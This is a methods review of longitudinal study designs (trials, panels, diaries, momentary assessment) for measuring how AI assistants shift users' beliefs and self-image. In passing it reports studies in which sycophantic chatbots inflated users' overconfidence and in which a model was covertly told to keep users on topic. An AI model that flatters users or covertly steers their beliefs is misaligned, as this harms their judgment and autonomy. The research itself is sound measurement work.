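# Longitudinal field methods for measuring how AI assistants change their users' beliefs

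## What the studies measure and why they last weeks

In longitudinal field studies, researchers ask the same people the same questions more than once as those people go about their ordinary lives. AI researchers use these methods to find out whether talking to an AI system for days, weeks or months changes what people believe about the world or themselves. Psychologists and survey researchers developed most of these methods to study mood, illness and voting, and they met most of the same difficulties long before there were chatbots to study.

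An assistant is a conversational AI system, whether marketed for general tasks, like ChatGPT, or for companionship. A belief is what a person takes to be true or right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can hold a belief without thinking about it at the time, so a survey answer may reflect a long-held opinion or one formed on reading the question. Researchers measure a belief as a position plus a degree of confidence, though some combine the two in a single slider from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Self-image means a person's beliefs about their own abilities, worth and standing compared with others.

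An assistant has changed a person's belief if, after some weeks of use, that belief differs from what it would have been without the assistant. In the usual notation, Y(1) is the answer a person would give after four weeks with the assistant, and Y(0) is the answer the same person would give after four weeks without it. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Researchers can observe only one of these answers, because a person either used the assistant during those weeks or did not, so every study design is a way to estimate the other.

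Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot's effect also depends on what people would have done without it, which might be a web search, a talk with a friend or nothing much. The choice of comparison can change the measured effect a good deal. In an experiment reported in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), people who discussed a misconception with an AI believed it 29.1 points less ten days later than people who had a neutral AI conversation. The gap was 12.2 points when the comparison was with people who read a textbook, and it was later no longer statistically reliable.

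### One user, four weeks

Dora, an invented user, is a bookkeeper who starts using an assistant in the evenings to redraft her emails and ask about the news. She has joined a study, and on the first day she rates her agreement with the statement "my country should build more nuclear power stations" at 40 out of 100. Four weeks later she rates it at 47.

The assistant may have caused the change. In the second week she asked it why her electricity bill had gone up, the conversation turned to power stations, and it gave her two arguments that were new to her. If the assistant is the cause, she would still be at 40 without that conversation, and the effect is 7 points.

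Dora's answer might also have risen 7 points without the assistant. Her town had a power cut that same week and her colleagues talked about it for days, which could have brought her to 47 on its own. Another possible explanation is regression to the mean. If Dora happened to answer a little low on the first day, because she was tired or her thumb slipped, her next answer will probably be higher whatever she does in between. Researchers who admit only people with extreme answers run into this problem.

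A group's average can also rise by 7 points when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose a study has ten people, five at 40 like Dora and five at 54, for an average of 47. If Dora and the other four at 40 get bored with the questionnaires and stop replying, the average becomes 54. A chart of weekly averages would show a rise, even though Dora's own record just stops.

Finally, Dora may hold the same view as before but use the scale differently. Over the month she has read in the assistant's answers about campaigners who want every reactor closed immediately. Next to them her doubts look mild, so she moves the slider up. Researchers call this response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to Howard and colleagues, who in 1979 had to explain why people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a programme meant to make them less so, even though they called it beneficial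 in interviews. They concluded that the participants had changed their standard for what counts as dogmatic. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* gives a simpler example, in which a patient rates a chronic pain at 7 out of 10, then has a kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same unchanged pain at 5.

With self-image, a changed standard is harder to tell apart from a changed belief. If Dora rates her own writing lower after a month of reading the assistant's tidy prose, she may have raised her standard or lowered her opinion of herself. Because self-image includes how a person compares with others, the higher standard may itself be the change the study is looking for. She may also have come to mean something else by "good writing". *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* classes this redefinition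 of the thing being rated as a separate form of response shift.

### What a comparison can repair

The standard remedy for the power cut is to assign the assistant at random. The two groups then differ at the start only by chance and live through the same news, so the average for the group without the assistant stands in for the missing Y(0).

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they believed, analyzed only those whose belief was at or above the midpoint of a 0–100 scale, and had an AI model argue against the theory. Belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points in a control group that chatted with the AI about cats and dogs, firefighters or the medical system. Those 1.4 points would have happened anyway, so the AI's arguments account for only the remaining 13.2.

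Researchers often restate such a difference as an effect size, d, which is the difference divided by a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. This lets readers compare results from different scales, provided they know which standard deviation was used. Costello and colleagues report d = 0.88 for the comparison with the control group, using the standard deviation of answers before the conversation. In a companion experiment, they divided a fall of 10.9 points by the average of the standard deviations before (15.6) and after (24.6), which gave d = 0.54. Dividing by the first alone would have given about 0.70.

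Random assignment helps less with the other two problems when the assistant causes them. If a month with the assistant changes how people use a scale, the groups will differ at the end even if nobody's opinion has changed. If the assistant bores or annoys people into leaving, the groups are no longer comparable. This loss of participants before a study ends is called attrition, and it can be uneven even in a single sitting. Costello and colleagues lost 5.1% of the people who argued with the AI and 0.8% of those who read one written message from it. When they reran the analysis as if everyone who left had kept the same belief, the AI conversation still lowered belief by 12.5 points more than the control conversation.

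Studies lose far more participants when they run for several weeks. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) invited Italian adults to four weekly conversations with an AI model. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four, and the published dataset keeps 770. Any trend across the four weeks therefore describes only this 29% of registrants, who were all willing to keep talking to an AI every week. The study also has no comparison group of people who didn't talk to an AI.

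A study can also produce its own result through reactivity, which is a change in what people do, think or report because someone is studying them. If Dora gets a questionnaire about nuclear power every few days, she may start reading about it. Giving both groups the same questionnaires only partly helps, because Dora, unlike someone in the other group, can ask the assistant the survey's question.

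When random assignment is impossible, researchers can compare participants with each other or compare each participant with themselves over time, and the two comparisons may give opposite results. People who doubt their writing may rely on an assistant most, so heavy users may rate their own writing lower than light users do (a between-person difference). The same heavy users may still rate their writing above their own usual level in weeks when they use the assistant more (a within-person change). Comparing participants with themselves removes the influence of everything stable about them, such as their schooling, but not of other things that were different that week, such as a deadline. It also requires enough answers to establish each participant's usual level, which is one reason these studies run for weeks.

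### What one conversation shows

The strongest evidence that assistants can change beliefs comes from experiments with a single conversation. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), studied 76,977 adults in the UK. Each person rated their agreement with a political position on a 0–100 scale, talked for about nine minutes with an AI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for the position, and then rated their agreement again. On average, the model moved people 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message that the same model had written.

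A conversation can shift a stated political opinion, and random assignment and samples of this size leave little doubt about the cause. The shift fades with time. When the team went back to some of the participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 2,782 people rate their attitudes again five to ten months after their conversations. The effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They point out that even this small effect is hard to attribute to politeness towards the researchers, because people have little reason to keep that up for months.

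Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, found even less durable effects. They had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans pick a political issue and discuss it with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one party or the other and either agreed or disagreed with them. The study mainly measured how people felt about the two parties and how far apart they thought the parties were. Talking to a chatbot from the other side that agreed with them narrowed the gap in participants' warmth toward the two parties by 5.3 points, compared with talking to one from their own side that agreed. Their own positions became neither more nor less extreme. At least four weeks later, 1,627 of them (82%) answered a second survey, which the researchers presented as an unrelated study. The only remaining difference was that people whose own side's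 chatbot had disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from their party on the issue.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that shifts in moral judgment persisted after two weeks and were, if anything, larger than on the day of the interaction. But the follow-up included about 45 people and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043), so it is weak evidence compared with the much larger samples in which effects faded.

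Fading is the other main reason to study people over weeks, because people who use an assistant come back to it. Suppose that one conversation shifts Dora's belief by 3 points and that half of any shift is gone a week later. If she has a conversation every week and each is as effective as the first, her total shift is 3 points after the first, 4.5 after the second and about 5.6 after the fourth, levelling off at 6. If the later conversations only repeat the first one's arguments, her total shift may never exceed 3. An experiment with one conversation cannot distinguish these cases, and both Kim and colleagues and the ten-month follow-up suggest testing repeated conversations next.

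Few studies with repeated sessions measure beliefs and compare them with those of a group that has no assistant. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), with sessions spread over a month, the share of participants' conversation that expressed agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, but people can agree with a chatbot during a chat without believing it afterwards. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people ask for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Feelings of closeness to the AI and judgments of its competence depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it was personalised. All three groups used an assistant, so the study can't show whether using one caused the changes they had in common. Its research questions concerned closeness, reliance, disclosure and regret. More generally, trials that run beyond a single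 session have so far measured loneliness, trust and closeness more thoroughly than beliefs about the world or the self.

The studies also differ from ordinary use in how the topic is chosen. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers assigned the issue and told the model which side to argue. In *Talk2AI*, the model had a hidden instruction never to let the user change the subject. Dora asks about her own electricity bill, and nobody has told her assistant to persuade her. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would keep up demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

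The people around Dora may also affect what she believes. Costello and colleagues asked participants how many of their friends and family shared the conspiracy theory. Even among those who reported the most, the AI lowered belief by 7.3 points more than the control conversation did. But participants gave their second rating right after the chat, before any friend could argue back, whereas Dora's colleagues have four weeks to do so.

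### The designs

Researchers use four main designs to restore repetition, free choice of topic and other people. In ecological momentary assessment (EMA), they send participants short questionnaires several times a day, usually to a phone. In a diary study, participants record events, thoughts or ratings daily or after each relevant event. In a panel survey, the same people answer the same questions in two or more rounds, called waves. In a trial, researchers randomly assign people to an assistant, a version of it or an amount of use. Current trials last from five days (Akbulut and colleagues) to 28 days (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 2026). Participants in the 28-day trial were to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The sizes and lengths for the other designs are rules of thumb, and many studies fall outside them.

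| Design | People | Measurements per person | Length | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | About 50 to 300 | 3 to 10 a day | 1 to 2 weeks | Does a person's rating move in the hours after using an assistant? |
| Diary study | About 50 to 500 | 1 a day, or 1 per relevant event | 1 to 4 weeks | On days of heavier use, does a person's belief differ from its usual level? |
| Panel survey | About 1,000 to several thousand | 2 to 6 waves | Months to years | Do people who take up an assistant change differently from people who do not? |
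| Trial | Hundreds to a few thousand | Before and after, often with daily or weekly ratings in between | 5 days to 4 weeks | How much difference does the assigned assistant, or the assigned amount of use, make on average? |

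## Asking about beliefs and self-image more than once

Longitudinal designs need questions that people can answer more than once. Each time, researchers ask a user for her current view on a topic such as nuclear power, and they calculate the change themselves. If they asked her whether the assistant had changed her mind, she would have to remember her old view and work out what changed it.

### Position and confidence

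The simplest format is an agreement item, a statement with a few labelled options. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model and rated how far they had been in the right on a scale from 1 to 7. A slider from 0 to 100 can record smaller changes. Someone who moved from 40 to 47 on the slider would probably choose the middle option both times on an item with five evenly spaced options. Imperial College London still recommends five options for its education questionnaires. It advises people considering a slider to check first whether they have enough respondents and good reason to attribute small differences to what they are evaluating.

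A single number also may not show how sure someone is. If Dora answers 40 to the statement about power stations, she may be fairly sure of a mild objection, or she may have no idea. A second question about certainty separates the two. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments, with 3,285 people, that measured both how extreme people's views were and how certain they were. Both rose after brief conversations with chatbots that validated people's political views, and both fell after conversations with chatbots that challenged those views.

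In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used one slider to measure both the stance and the strength of a belief. They had 304 American adults judge 24 claims, half factual and half matters of opinion, before and after reading a short AI reply. The slider ran from 0 ("certainly false" or "completely disagree") to 100 (the opposite), and it skipped 50 so that everyone had to take a side. The researchers subtracted 50 from each answer and used the sign of the result as the stance and its distance from zero as the strength.

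Call the first answer x_i and the second x_p. A belief switch occurs if x_i · x_p < 0, meaning that the person crossed the midpoint. The belief shift is a · (x_p − x_i), where a is 1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it, so a positive shift is a move towards the AI's side. Wu and colleagues sorted all the answers into five categories. The examples below are invented and assume that the AI supported the claim.

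| Category | Example on the 0–100 slider | Belief shift | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 40 to 65 | +25 | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement | 70 to 85 | +15 | 28.7% |
| Weakening | 20 to 35 | +15 | 9.0% |
| Unchanged | 40 to 40 | 0 | 22.1% |
| Deviation | 70 to 55 | −15 | 19.3% |

A study that recorded only reversals would have missed the reinforced and weakened beliefs, which make up 37.7% of the answers. It would also have missed that emphatic replies moved people further towards the AI than hesitant ones did (13.2 points against 10.6), because emphatic replies did not reverse significantly more stances. Neutral replies moved people further than hesitant ones and also reversed significantly more stances.

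The deviations are odd, since these people moved away from what the AI had told them. Some had misread it. Participants misidentified the AI's side in 9.8% of cases, and deviations fell to 12.2% when Wu and colleagues re-sorted the answers by what people thought the AI had said. Others may have put the slider in a slightly different place, because a move of one point counted as a change. It is unclear how often this happened, since nobody in the study answered twice without reading an AI reply in between.

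### Corrected beliefs and unaided skill

A rating scale can show that a belief has changed, but researchers need questions with known answers to tell whether it has become more accurate. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 people estimated the attitudes of the opposing US party on six items, talked for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical member of that party, and estimated again. Their second estimates were 0.39 points closer to the truth on a five-point scale. Their warmth towards the other party also rose by 4.3 points out of 100, but that rating has no right answer to check it against.

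People may also answer more accurately only because an assistant has just given them the answer. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* separated this effect from improvement in people's own skill by testing them before, during and after using an assistant, in sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4. The researchers recruited 105 adults in the US and UK, of whom 67 remained after 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. In each session, participants first looked at four news headlines with images, two real and two fake, marked each as real or fake, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. They then discussed the same four items with an AI model, for up to nine exchanges each, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items on their own. The researchers had removed from their pool of 55 items the six that the AI got wrong, so the assistant was unusually reliable.

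After the conversations, participants were on average 21.3 percentage points more accurate on the items they had discussed. On the new items that followed, their accuracy declined over the month and was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of this drop came from judging fake items to be real. Accuracy at the start of the session, before any help that day, was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so chance could explain the difference.

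The score at the start of a session is the best measure of lasting skill, because participants had by then spent two weeks away from the study's assistant. These scores show no sign that participants had learned to spot fakes, and no firm evidence that they had got worse. The larger drop appeared only within minutes of using the assistant. Reliance on the AI would explain it, but so would fatigue after half an hour of judging headlines, if people tired of the task more quickly by the third session. The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so it cannot separate the two explanations. It also doesn't show whether the corrected beliefs lasted. Participants saw a couple of old items again in weeks 2 and 4, but the researchers left those out of the accuracy results.

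Some participants thought they had learned a good deal. The researchers classify 18 of the 67 as sceptics who came to trust the AI, and one of these said in week 4 that the AI had taught them to cross-check sources. The categories are loose (the paper quotes one participant as an example of two of them), but they show why self-reported skills also need to be tested.

### Self-image

Self-efficacy is a person's confidence that they can do a particular task. A good item names a task hard enough that not everyone will claim they can do it, such as "I can write a polite refusal to an angry client without help". *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) measured self-efficacy before and after more than 90 novice counsellors practised on simulated patients, some of them with AI feedback. Self-efficacy rose modestly, by about the same amount with feedback as without.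 The counsellors' confidence matched their observed skill poorly, and those in the lowest quarter overestimated themselves the most. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) tracked self-efficacy over weeks of coaching by an exercise chatbot and found an average change of −0.03 points a week, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Reported step counts rose over the same period. Either the participants walked more without feeling more capable, or the question was not sensitive enough to detect the difference.

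Self-esteem is broader and concerns a person's worth as a whole. The standard measure is the Rosenberg scale, which has ten statements such as "I am able to do things as well as most people". According to *Emotional self-knowledge profiles and relationships with mental health indicators*, scores two weeks apart correlate at 0.85 to 0.88. This stability is useful for describing a person but may be a drawback when studying change, and *Cognitive behavioral group treatment for low self-esteem in psychosis* notes that the scale may not be very sensitive to change. For daily use, *Feminine Gender Role Discrepancy Strain and Women's Self-Esteem* shortens the scale to three statements about that day, including "I felt worthwhile", and reports a reliability of 0.77 for day-to-day changes.

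People can also rate themselves against the average person. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, people who talked briefly with validating chatbots were more likely to think they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Such a rating can also rise because someone thinks less of other people.

Dora may wonder whether "my writing" includes the assistant's help, so researchers can ask her to rate her writing both with and without it. In the survey reported in *Does Access to Generative AI for Learning Change High School Students*, 7,509 Mexican students who passed attention checks rated themselves in maths and in writing, once as they would be without AI and once with it. Each rating had five items on a scale from 1 ("not good at all") to 7 ("extremely good"). Averaging the five items would have mixed gains with losses, because with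 AI the students rated themselves higher in comparisons with their peers and between school subjects, but expected to perform less well in future. They rated their ability higher only in maths, and their capacity to learn new material higher only in writing.

The gap between the two ratings is the students' own estimate of what AI does for them. They gave both ratings in a single questionnaire, and the gap could exist even if no student's self-image had changed over time. The gap was wider among students who used AI more for the subject, but they may have used it more because they expected more from it. Pan, Glick and Xu (2026) explain in *How Motivation Relates to Generative AI Use* that following up with the students would be difficult because the survey was anonymous.

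People's estimates of how much AI helps them can be far off. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly assigned 211 undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic with or without access to AI, then tested them all without it. A week later the AI group scored 3.9 percentage points higher, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Students who had studied without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points, while those who had been allowed to use it estimated a gain of 3.0 points. One group had to imagine studying with AI and the other without it, but because assignment was random, the hour's session probably changed what students believed about AI and themselves.

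Participants in the same experiment also rated their own knowledge from 0 to 10. Right after studying, the AI group scored 7.2 points higher on the test than the others but rated their knowledge no higher. The self-rating alone would have missed this difference.

Researchers can measure this mismatch by subtracting the score people predict from the score they get. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) did so with 704 people and a six-question test. People who had learned without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions and those who had learned with AI alone by 0.53, but the differences among the study's five groups could be due to chance. By contrast, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people who solved logic problems with an AI model available scored about 3 points above the norm but overestimated their scores by about 4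 points. How people rate their work with an assistant is therefore a poor substitute for how they rate what they can do alone.

### Why change is harder to measure than level

The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from real differences between them. The rest is error, such as when someone's thumb slips. Suppose a slider has a reliability of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 20. The variance is then 400, of which 340 comes from real differences and 60 from error. Suppose also that answers in the first and second waves correlate at 0.75.

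Subtracting one wave from the other removes most of the real differences, because a person's general leaning is in both answers. It doesn't remove the error, because each answer has its own. The changes have a variance of 2 × 400 × (1 − 0.75) = 200, and 2 × 60 = 120 of that is error. Only 80 out of 200 is real, so a slider with a reliability of 0.85 measures change with a reliability of 0.40. In general, if both waves are equally reliable and equally spread out, the reliability of the difference is

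(r_xx − r_xy) / (1 − r_xy),

where r_xx is the reliability of a single wave and r_xy the correlation between waves. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives the version for unequal reliabilities and draws an awkward conclusion from it. A stable, well-tested questionnaire, given twice in quick succession to people who change only modestly, produces a correlation close to its reliability, and the reliability of the difference then approaches zero. If people change by very different amounts, the correlation falls and the problem shrinks. At a correlation of 0.50, the same slider measures change with a reliability of 0.70.

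Low reliability does less harm to estimates of the average change than to analyses of who changed, such as whether heavy users shifted more than light ones. *Beyond classical metrics* points out that if an assistant moved everybody by exactly 5 points, the reliability would be zero even with a perfect slider, because there would be no real variation in change to detect. The average would still be right. Errors largely cancel in a group, so with 400 people and the figures above, the standard error of the average change is only 0.7 points.

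For one person, the error doesn't cancel. Clinical researchers therefore use a threshold called the reliable change index, set out in *Specialized inpatient treatment of adult anorexia nervosa*. The smallest change that exceeds measurement error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 · SD · √(2(1 − r_xx)).

With a standard deviation of 20 and a reliability of 0.85, the threshold is about 21 points. Dora's move from 40 to 47 is well below that, and the slider would need a reliability of about 0.98 for a 7-point change to count. Asking several questions about the same belief lowers the threshold. If a single item has a reliability of 0.60, the threshold is 35 points, but averaging three such items with independent errors reduces it to about 20.

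Individual changes in AI studies vary widely. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people's confidence in their guesses about a hidden number rule rose by 5.4 points on average after they used an ordinary GPT model. The standard deviation of these changes was 22.7 points, which gives d = 0.24. Perhaps the model made some people much surer and others much less sure, but much of the spread could also be error. We can't tell which from the average and standard deviation alone.

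These formulas assume that the errors in the two answers are unrelated. Wu and colleagues showed participants a mark at their earlier answer when they answered again, which reduces accidental changes but may also keep the new answers close to the earlier ones.

### Ceilings and fresh items

Someone who answers 95 on a scale that ends at 100 can rise by only 5 points. When many people start near the top of a scale (a ceiling effect) or the bottom (a floor effect), a study will underestimate change in that direction. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), a study in which people argued about politics with a chatbot, anticipated this problem in its questions about support for democratic norms and kept those hypotheses exploratory.

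A ceiling can also distort comparisons. On the slider Wu and colleagues used, a person at 90 can move at most 10 points towards an AI that agrees, but 90 points towards one that disagrees. They found shifts about 25 points smaller when people thought the AI agreed with them, and the scale causes part of that gap. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing questions beforehand and keeping those with answers spread around the middle.

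Researchers also have to decide whether to repeat the same items or write new ones. To track Dora's belief about power stations, they must repeat the same statement. But she may remember her last answer, and *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test* (2024) suggests that an early test can itself prolong an effect. To measure a skill, they need new items, because people can remember that a particular headline was fake. The new items may be harder or easier than the old ones, though, and that difference would look like a change in skill. In their essay task, Contractor and Reyes wrote two questions for each topic and randomly chose which one each student got first, so any difference in difficulty affected both sessions about equally.

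### When the scale changes its meaning

People may read a question differently when they are asked it again, even if the wording is identical. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* reviewed 150 studies of patients, 130 of which detected some response shift. Where people had changed their internal standard, the typical size was d = 0.20 to 0.30. On a slider with a standard deviation of 20, that would be 4 to 6 points, nearly as much as Dora's whole change. The review covers health questionnaires, so how often a month with an assistant changes people's internal standards is an open question.

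Howard and colleagues proposed a check, the then-test, when they introduced the term. At the end of the study, Dora rates her present view and then uses her present standard to rate the view she held on the first day. In *Agreement between pre-post measures of change and transition ratings*, patients' physical functioning improved by 15.1 points out of 100 when measured from their original ratings and by 16.9 points when measured from their retrospective ones. Only half as many patients gave the retrospective rating, so the small gap may reflect who answered. The then-test also relies on memory. If Dora believes that the assistant has made her a better writer, she may infer that she was a worse one before.

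With several items per belief, researchers can test statistically whether the items still relate to one another as they did at the start. They can't do this with a single slider answered twice, as Mohiyeddini points out, but they can add a vignette, a short fixed description that people rate in every wave. For example, Dora might read about an invented neighbour who wants one new reactor and no more, then rate how strongly that neighbour supports nuclear power. If her rating changes over the month, the way she uses the scale has probably changed. In a trial, researchers can check whether these ratings changed more among people who had the assistant.

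## Ecological momentary assessment: short questions during the day

If a researcher asks Dora at the end of the month how capable she felt after using the assistant, she has to recall many evenings and average them. The evening she remembers best may have been unusual. In ecological momentary assessment (EMA), researchers ask her several times a day how capable she feels right then, and average her answers themselves. The method grew out of experience sampling. *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden*, by Eisele, Vachon and colleagues, cites a 1983 paper by Larson and Csikszentmihalyi for experience sampling. Many psychologists use the two names interchangeably.

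Answers given in the moment can differ from answers given from memory. Eisele and colleagues gave students either a short or a long questionnaire several times a day for two weeks. During those weeks, students with the long version reported paying less attention to the questions. When asked afterwards about the whole two weeks, the two groups reported the same amount of carelessness. Faulty memory may explain the discrepancy, but the momentary figure is also more precise because it averages many answers.

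### When the phone asks

Most studies send prompts at random times within fixed blocks. *Momentary solitude and affective experiences* divided each day into five two-hour blocks and sent one questionnaire at a random time in each, with reminders after 10 and 20 minutes. The blocks spread the questions over the day, and the random times keep people from predicting a prompt and preparing for it.

Prompts at fixed times are easier to fit into a routine. Response rates are higher with fixed times in some meta-analyses but not all, according to m-Path's *Predictors of response compliance in ESM / EMA research*, an overview on the website of an EMA app. But fixed times can miss important moments. If Dora gets prompts at 9:00, 13:00 and 17:00, none will reach her just after an evening with the assistant.

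An event such as the end of a chat can also trigger a prompt. This records Dora's view of a decision while the conversation is fresh, but researchers also need prompts at random times to provide ordinary moments for comparison. They also need to keep the answers away from the assistant. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, participants rated their emotional state before each session, and the software passed the ratings to the chatbot before it wrote its opening message. Sharing the ratings may improve the support, but in a study of belief change it would make the questionnaire part of the treatment.

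Each prompt has a response window, after which the questionnaire closes. Eisele and colleagues gave students 90 seconds to start. *Mentalizing under stress and psychotic experiences* allowed 15 minutes, and other studies allow an hour. With a long window, a participant can finish a meeting first, but may then describe how they feel after the meeting, or wait until they are in a better mood.

### Beliefs that move within a day

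Asking five times a day only makes sense for beliefs that can change between prompts, such as confidence in a decision just discussed. Dora may be unsure at noon whether to turn down a client, but certain by three o'clock after talking it over with the assistant. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants each day whether they would act on the advice the chatbot had given them that day. For EMA, it is better to ask Dora how sure she is about the decision itself, because she can answer that whether or not she has used an assistant.

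The questions could also measure how competent a person feels in the moment. In the protocol for *The needs of parents and their network to influence physical activity*, parents report four times a day on how competent they feel with their child. Dora could similarly be asked how capable she feels of finishing the letter in front of her without help.

A participant's view of nuclear power changes too slowly to track with prompts during the day. If it moves from 40 to 47 over four weeks, the average change is a quarter of a point a day, or 0.05 points between prompts at five prompts a day, which no slider can detect. After answering the same question 70 times, she would probably just enter the same number from habit. Researchers should measure beliefs that change this slowly at the start and end of the study.

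*Mobile App–Based Tracking of Daily Explicit and Implicit Sense of Agency* (Shirai, Sugisaki and colleagues, 2026) followed 100 adults in Japan for three months, measuring their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their effects. The study did not involve AI, but it is a rare long record of a belief about the self. An app sent three prompts a day at random times, and participants were to answer at least one of them within an hour. To reduce the burden on participants, the researchers cut a 13-item scale to three statements, such as "I am in full control of what I do", for a total score between 3 and 45.

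Stable differences between people accounted for 77% of the variation in repeated answers (an intraclass correlation of 0.77, from a variance of 66.3 between people and 20.2 within them). The app therefore mostly recorded each person's usual level three times a day, and Shirai and colleagues recommend measuring this kind of agency less often. The wording probably contributes, since people can answer "I am in full control of what I do" in general terms. Answers to a question about the last hour might vary more.

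A low intraclass correlation isn't necessarily better. The same app included an indirect test of agency, in which participants judged when a clock changed colour, once after starting the clock themselves and once when it started on its own. The scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.02, and a person's score hardly predicted their next one. This form of agency may really change from hour to hour, but a test that recorded almost only error would produce the same result.

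Average scores on the three statements fell by 0.008 points a day, or about 0.7 points over 90 days. Among women they fell by 0.019 points a day (p < 0.001). When the researchers checked the estimate for women by repeatedly resampling whole participants, the 95% interval ran from a fall of 0.041 to a rise of 0.003. The 13,391 observations came from only 100 people, and an analysis that does not fully account for this can make a slow trend look more certain than it is.

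### A protocol for assistant users

A workable schedule for people like Dora is five prompts a day for 14 days, one at a random time in each of five 2.5-hour blocks between 9:00 and 21:30. Prompts are at least an hour apart, and participants have 30 minutes to answer each one, with a reminder after 10 minutes. That makes 70 prompts per person. If compliance (the share of prompts answered) is 75%, a typical participant would answer about 52.

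| Question | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Since the last prompt, where have you looked for help or information? (a person, a web search, an AI assistant, elsewhere, nowhere) | Every prompt |
| What was it about? (work, money, health, news, relationships, other, nothing) | Every prompt |
| Think of the decision most on your mind. How sure are you about what to do? (0–100, with a box to tick if this is a new decision) | Every prompt |
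| How capable do you feel of doing your current task without help? (0–100) | Every prompt |
| In the last hour, how far did you decide for yourself what to do? (0–100) | Every prompt |
| How pressed for time are you? (0–100) | Every prompt |
| How good is your mood? (0–100) | Every prompt |
| One of five rotating questions, such as "How good are your own ideas today?" (0–100) | Each once a day |

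The first question lists the assistant among other sources of help, so that it doesn't reveal what the study is about. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar question for young people at risk, asking whether they had reached out to a parent, a therapist or a chatbot. Everyone gets eight questions whatever they answer, because some participants would soon stop reporting assistant use if it led to five extra questions.

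Rotation allows more topics without longer questionnaires. Each rotating question is asked 14 times and gets about 10 answers per person instead of 52, which is enough to estimate that person's average but too few to track changes from hour to hour. Ten items take one to two minutes in the parents' study, so eight items at 52 prompts would take Dora roughly an hour over the two weeks, not counting the interruptions.

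### How many prompts people answer

Average compliance in EMA studies is around 79%, according to m-Path, but it varies widely across studies and participants. People miss the first prompt of the day more often than later ones, and tend to answer fewer prompts as a study goes on. Studies that pay participants have higher compliance, though larger payments don't consistently raise it.

Meta-analyses have reached different conclusions about whether compliance is lower when studies send more prompts. *Ecological momentary assessment* (Wrzus and Neubauer, 2022) covered 477 articles. According to the summary in *Study Features and Response Compliance in Ecological Momentary Assessment Research*, most studies sent six prompts a day for a week, and the number of prompts was unrelated to compliance. But *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2021), which drew on 488 studies, found lower compliance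 in studies with more prompts in total and in those that ran for more days.

Comparing studies can't isolate the effect of prompt frequency on compliance, because researchers who increase one burden on participants tend to reduce another. In the 125 articles reviewed in *Compliance with ecological momentary assessment protocols in substance users*, studies with longer questionnaires sent fewer prompts (r = −0.52). In *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data in Youth Ecological Momentary Assessment*, studies with more prompts a day ran for fewer days (r = −0.40). If studies with nine prompts a day usually have short questionnaires, their compliance could look good even if frequent prompts reduce it.

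Experiments can separate the effects of questionnaire length and prompt frequency. Eisele and colleagues randomly assigned 163 students to questionnaires of 30 or 60 items, three, six or nine times a day. The longer questionnaire reduced compliance. For a woman receiving three prompts a day, their model estimated compliance at 89% with 30 items and 84% with 60. The number of prompts had no detectable effect on compliance or on how burdensome students found the questionnaires. However, students who received more prompts also received more money, which may have hidden an effect. Compliance fell over time in all groups, for example from 91% on the first day to 84% on the fourteenth.

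A second experiment, *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, compared three prompts a day with nine. Participants who received nine felt clearly more burdened (d = 0.83, relative to the spread between participants). They answered 68% of their prompts, compared with 71% in the three-prompt group, a difference that could be due to chance.

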